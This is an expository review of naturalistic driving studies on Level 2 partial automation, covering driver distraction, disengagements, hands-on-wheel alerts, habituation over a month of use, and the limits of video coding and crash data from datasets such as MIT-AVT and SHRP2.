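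Kim, Song and Doerzaph (2020), in *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and Their Consequences*, examined 44 of the 50 owners. They found automation in use in 47 of 235 events, or 20 percent. That was 76 more events than in the earlier analysis, but only two more with automation on. The 14 additional drivers may have seldom used it. Kim and colleagues also had people check the program's reading of the dashboard for every event, which may have corrected some mistakes.

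Examining individual events was more informative than comparing the rates. In 20 of the 47 events, the driver switched off adaptive cruise control as another vehicle was cutting in. The system seemed unable to recognize a car still moving over from the next lane. In another six, the automation should have prevented the event but neither reacted nor warned the driver. Engineers can use such cases to find weaknesses in a system even if there are too few to estimate a risk.

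Kim and colleagues also report that drivers misused the automation in 57 percent of the 47 events, mostly by doing something unrelated to driving, which happened in slightly over half of the events. Judging whether these secondary tasks contributed to the events requires a baseline from ordinary driving. Dunn and colleagues found the owners doing a secondary task in 58 percent of ordinary epochs with both features on. The two analyses used different time windows, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that secondary tasks were more common before events.

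### Did automation make drivers more distracted?

Researchers can study whether drivers do more secondary tasks with automation on without waiting for crashes. Dunn and colleagues compared 200 ten-second epochs in which owners had both features on with 200 in which the same owners could have used them but didn't. They matched each pair by driver, speed, time of day, and weekday or weekend. The owners did secondary tasks in 58 percent of the epochs with the features on and 47 percent of those without. The odds of doing a task that required their eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high with automation on (interval 1.20 to 2.74).

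The drivers of the borrowed cars showed the opposite pattern, doing secondary tasks in 60 percent of epochs with both features on and 69 percent with neither on. Dunn and colleagues suggest that people first test an unfamiliar system without fully trusting it, and later start to rely on it too much. The owners already knew their cars, while most of the borrowers had little or no experience with such systems.

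This explanation is plausible, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The owners chose to buy cars with this technology, and the researchers matched epochs only for the owners. Russell and colleagues adjusted for traffic, weather and type of area, and found that the difference among the borrowers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0506). To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first day with the automation until they were used to it.

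*Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies* uses four naturalistic datasets to compare how often drivers do secondary tasks, how long each task lasts and what share of the time the tasks take up.

### When the automation switches off

Disengagements are much more common than crashes, and the car's signals can show exactly when each disengagement happens, so researchers can collect hundreds of cases from a few drivers. They can also compare the same person on the same road a few seconds apart, which removes many of the differences that complicate event rates.

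*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* examined 290 non-emergency disengagements. Drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than with it off. They looked less often at places relevant to driving, such as mirrors, and most often at their laps or the center console. Twenty-two percent of the glances at the lap and console lasted more than two seconds. Glances at the road lasted about as long with Autopilot on as with it off.

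The model reproduces these patterns statistically, so engineers can use it to simulate a typical Autopilot driver. But drivers don't switch Autopilot off at random. Someone about to change lanes or leave the highway will check the mirrors whether or not the automation is on, so some of the difference may come from what drivers were about to do rather than from the automation.

The MIT team's larger study of Autopilot disengagements, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, has a similar weakness. Dunn and colleagues report its main result as showing that drivers either anticipated the problem or responded immediately in situations that required them to act. This is reassuring about the problems drivers noticed, but it doesn't cover any they missed while Autopilot stayed on.

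Drivers don't choose when a partial automation system disengages by itself. MIT researchers studying Super Cruise, Cadillac's hands-free system, lent cars to 14 people for a month each. The participants drove 5,514 miles with the system on, and it disengaged by itself 265 times, about once every 21 miles. For the 187 disengagements with usable video and at least ten seconds of prior Super Cruise use, coders labeled the driver's gaze and hands in every frame from ten seconds before to ten seconds after.

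Before the system disengaged, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78 percent of the time. Most had at least one hand back on it within 1.5 seconds. Drivers who had been hands-free took 2.4 seconds on average to take over the steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those who already had a hand on the wheel. (Super Cruise keeps steering in the meantime.)

Drivers' visual attention took longer to recover, and started returning to the road only after about six seconds. They had looked at the road about 80 percent of the time before the disengagement, but 69 percent in the ten seconds after it. The share of time they spent looking at the instruments rose from 6 to 24 percent, probably because they wanted to know what had happened. The alert got them to put their hands back on the wheel, but it also drew their eyes to the dashboard just as they had to take over.

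### Alerts that drivers answered in time

Russell and colleagues studied alerts that told drivers to put their hands on the wheel. Drivers already had a hand on the wheel in 331 of the 449 alerts sampled. They reacted within five seconds to 95 of the other 118, taking 0.94 seconds on average. Some of those who didn't react were deliberately testing how long the car would keep steering.

Three of the five models showed a silent visual prompt before the full alert. Russell and colleagues looked only at prompts that came just before a full alert, so their sample excluded any prompt that led a driver to touch the wheel in time to prevent the alert. Drivers failed to respond to 108 of the 129 prompts in the sample, or 84 percent, but that rate cannot be used to judge how well the prompts worked overall.

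Researchers can avoid this problem by counting every prompt, whatever happened next. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study by IIHS and MIT, did this for a Tesla Model 3. Of 3,858 sequences of reminders, 98 percent ended at the first, silent stage. This shows how much the sampling rule can affect the answer, though not that the earlier prompts worked equally well, because the cars and sensors were different.

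### How MIT-AVT recorded whole trips

MIT-AVT's recorder was built for long-term use. As Fridman and colleagues describe it, the study had 122 drivers and 29 vehicles when they published their updated figures. Owners, mostly of Teslas, took part for more than a year. Other people borrowed a car for a month after about an hour and a half of training. The recordings go through these steps:

1. A small computer in the trunk starts when the car's network becomes active. It records three or four high-definition cameras, sound, position and motion. It also saves the network's raw messages, including some that nobody can decode yet.
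2. The team copies the data to a server and removes unusable trips, such as those with a driver who had not consented or with a missing camera.
3. Software lines up the videos at 30 frames per second and attaches the nearest network message to each frame. A researcher can then see where the driver was looking in the frame when Autopilot switched off.
4. Neural networks estimate where the driver is looking, how the driver is sitting and what is on the road. When the network messages don't reveal the state of the automation, a program can read it from video of the instruments.
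5. People label examples for training the neural networks and review the data.

Borrowers also filled in questionnaires before and after their month with the car and gave an interview at the end. The questions covered how much they trusted the technology and what they thought it could do. The answers can reveal mistaken beliefs that gaze tracking would miss, such as when a driver looks at the road but believes the car will stop for a red light.

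### How much people use the automation

Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (2024) used 47 vehicles from a newer VTTI study. In trips where drivers used partial automation, it was on for an average of 7.2 of 22.8 minutes, or about 32 percent of the time. (Safe-D is a federally funded university research center.)

That percentage leaves out trips on which nobody used the automation, so the automation's share of all driving must be lower. Among the owners Dunn and colleagues studied, both features were on for about 12 percent of all driving time. Drivers in the newer study mostly used the automation on highways, as its designers intended, and they usually overrode it by braking or accelerating. VTTI funded the data collection itself, partly because the technology had spread from luxury cars to ordinary ones.

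In the NHTSA study, Russell and colleagues found secondary tasks in 78 percent of epochs from the longest trips and 61 percent of those from the shortest. Talking to a passenger contributed most to the difference, occurring in 32 percent of epochs from the longest trips and 13 percent from the shortest. People may be more likely to take someone along on a long drive, so the difference does not necessarily show that drivers get bored.

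To study long drives more directly, VTTI asked another 48 people to drive a Tesla for about four hours, half of them at night. Russell and colleagues report results similar to those of the main study.

### What drivers learn in a month

IIHS and MIT lent ten people a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to hold the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with the system as they were at the start. They were also more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement from driving, such as using a phone. Ratios this large can come from a very low starting rate, so they don't show how much of the time the drivers had their hands off the wheel.

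The later study by Mueller and colleagues shows more fully how habits change. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The car infers from movements of the steering wheel whether the driver is holding it. If it detects no movement for a while, it flashes a light and shows a message. It then adds sounds, and if the driver still doesn't respond, it slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

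| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By week 4, drivers were getting 26 percent more first-stage reminders per mile and 64 percent fewer escalated ones. In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from week 1 to week 4. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the car escalated its reminders. If researchers had counted only lockouts, they would have concluded that drivers were becoming more attentive.

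The evidence for escalated reminders is weaker because there were only 72, and one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts. The coders also watched only the periods around reminders, so the study can't show what drivers did during the rest of their time with Autopilot.

Drivers who grow less attentive over a month with partial automation may just be getting used to a new car. To separate the two effects, a University of Utah study asked drivers not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day a week. Thirty people each drove a borrowed car to work for six to eight weeks. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports that the changes in multitasking may reflect drivers becoming more comfortable in the cars, regardless of the automation. Drivers also got more warnings from the system as they gained experience, much as drivers did in the Tesla study.

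Including a day without automation is a simple improvement on purely naturalistic studies. It makes the study slightly less realistic, but the comparison between driving with and without automation no longer depends on when drivers chose to switch the system on.

### Where people still check the computer

Researchers have mostly used computers to find the moments to study and people to interpret them. Mueller and colleagues used the car's data to tell when Autopilot was on, but trained annotators labeled gaze, hands and secondary activities frame by frame. A second annotator then reviewed 30 percent of the epochs, and a senior annotator at MIT reviewed another 10 percent.

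VTTI trained a neural network to read the dashboard icons in the owners' cars, using pictures of each model's icons. Dunn and colleagues had to exclude six vehicles because the network made too many mistakes. These usually happened because different icons appeared in the same place or because of the icons' size or style. Such mistakes are serious because they put driving in the wrong group. If automation were on 24 percent of the time and the network were right 95 percent of the time whether it was on or off, about 14 percent of the driving labeled as automated would be manual.

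Small errors also make long lapses hard to measure. An 80-second glance away from the road takes up 2,400 frames. At 99.1 percent accuracy, which Fridman and Reimer reached with human help, a program would get about 22 of those frames wrong. If the errors were scattered, the record would show many short glances instead of one long one. Researchers can set the program to ignore very brief interruptions, but it may then erase real, quick looks at the road.

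People who code video also make mistakes. IIHS first reported that drivers of the Volvo were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month. It later found errors in the video coding and had all the footage from those cars recoded, which showed that drivers were more than three times as likely to do so.

Researchers have also begun applying vision-language models to SHRP2's recordings. ScVLM, for example, works on short clips around moments VTTI's coders already marked. A model that describes such clips well would save people time, but it wouldn't find the events that VTTI's triggers missed unless someone also ran it on the rest of the video.

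### Does cheap coding remove the old limit?

The labor of coding video by hand has limited researchers' ability to find each driver's longest lapse, compare early and late minutes of the same trip, and go back to look for something they hadn't thought of before. A program that could code every frame as well as the best human coder, at almost no cost, would remove that limit.

Even perfect coding of every frame would not add crashes to the data. SHRP2 captured 112 severe crashes in at least 34 million miles. At that rate, researchers would expect fewer than one in the NHTSA study's 216,585 miles and fewer than two in MIT-AVT's 511,638. Perfect coding could show how often Autopilot drivers look away for 20 seconds, but researchers would still need far more driving to measure how much that raises the risk of a serious crash.

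Some behavior also isn't visible in the recordings. In the Tesla study, darkness, sunglasses and other problems left no usable glance data for 32 percent of first-stage reminders and 11 of 16 lockouts. Better software might recover some of these cases, but not those where the camera didn't capture the driver's eyes. The loss is worst for the drivers who ignored the most warnings, whom researchers would most like to observe.

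### What researchers still use SHRP2 for

SHRP2 had no partial automation, so researchers can use its data to study how people drive without it. Dunn and colleagues, for example, compared their drivers with SHRP2's. Errors in handling the car, such as an improper turn, occurred in 1.6 to 1.7 percent of their sample, compared with 4.8 percent in SHRP2. The difference can't be attributed to automation, because the newer studies had different drivers, cars and roads. The length of the window examined can also distort such comparisons. Russell and colleagues warn that they looked for secondary tasks in 15-second windows, whereas SHRP2's coders used six-second windows for baselines.

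Engineers also use SHRP2's events to test technology that its cars didn't have. Herbers and Stowe (2022), in *Impacts of Connected Vehicle Technology on Automated Vehicle Safety*, reconstructed crashes and near-crashes from the recordings. They then compared systems that detect only what is in their line of sight with systems that let vehicles communicate. A car hidden behind a truck can still transmit its position by radio.

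The near-crashes are also useful for testing computer models of human drivers. Each one includes a hazard and a record of when a real driver reacted, so engineers can present a model with the same hazard and compare when it reacts. But a model that matches only drivers who reacted in time would probably be too alert, so engineers also need to test it on the crashes, including those in which the driver never braked.
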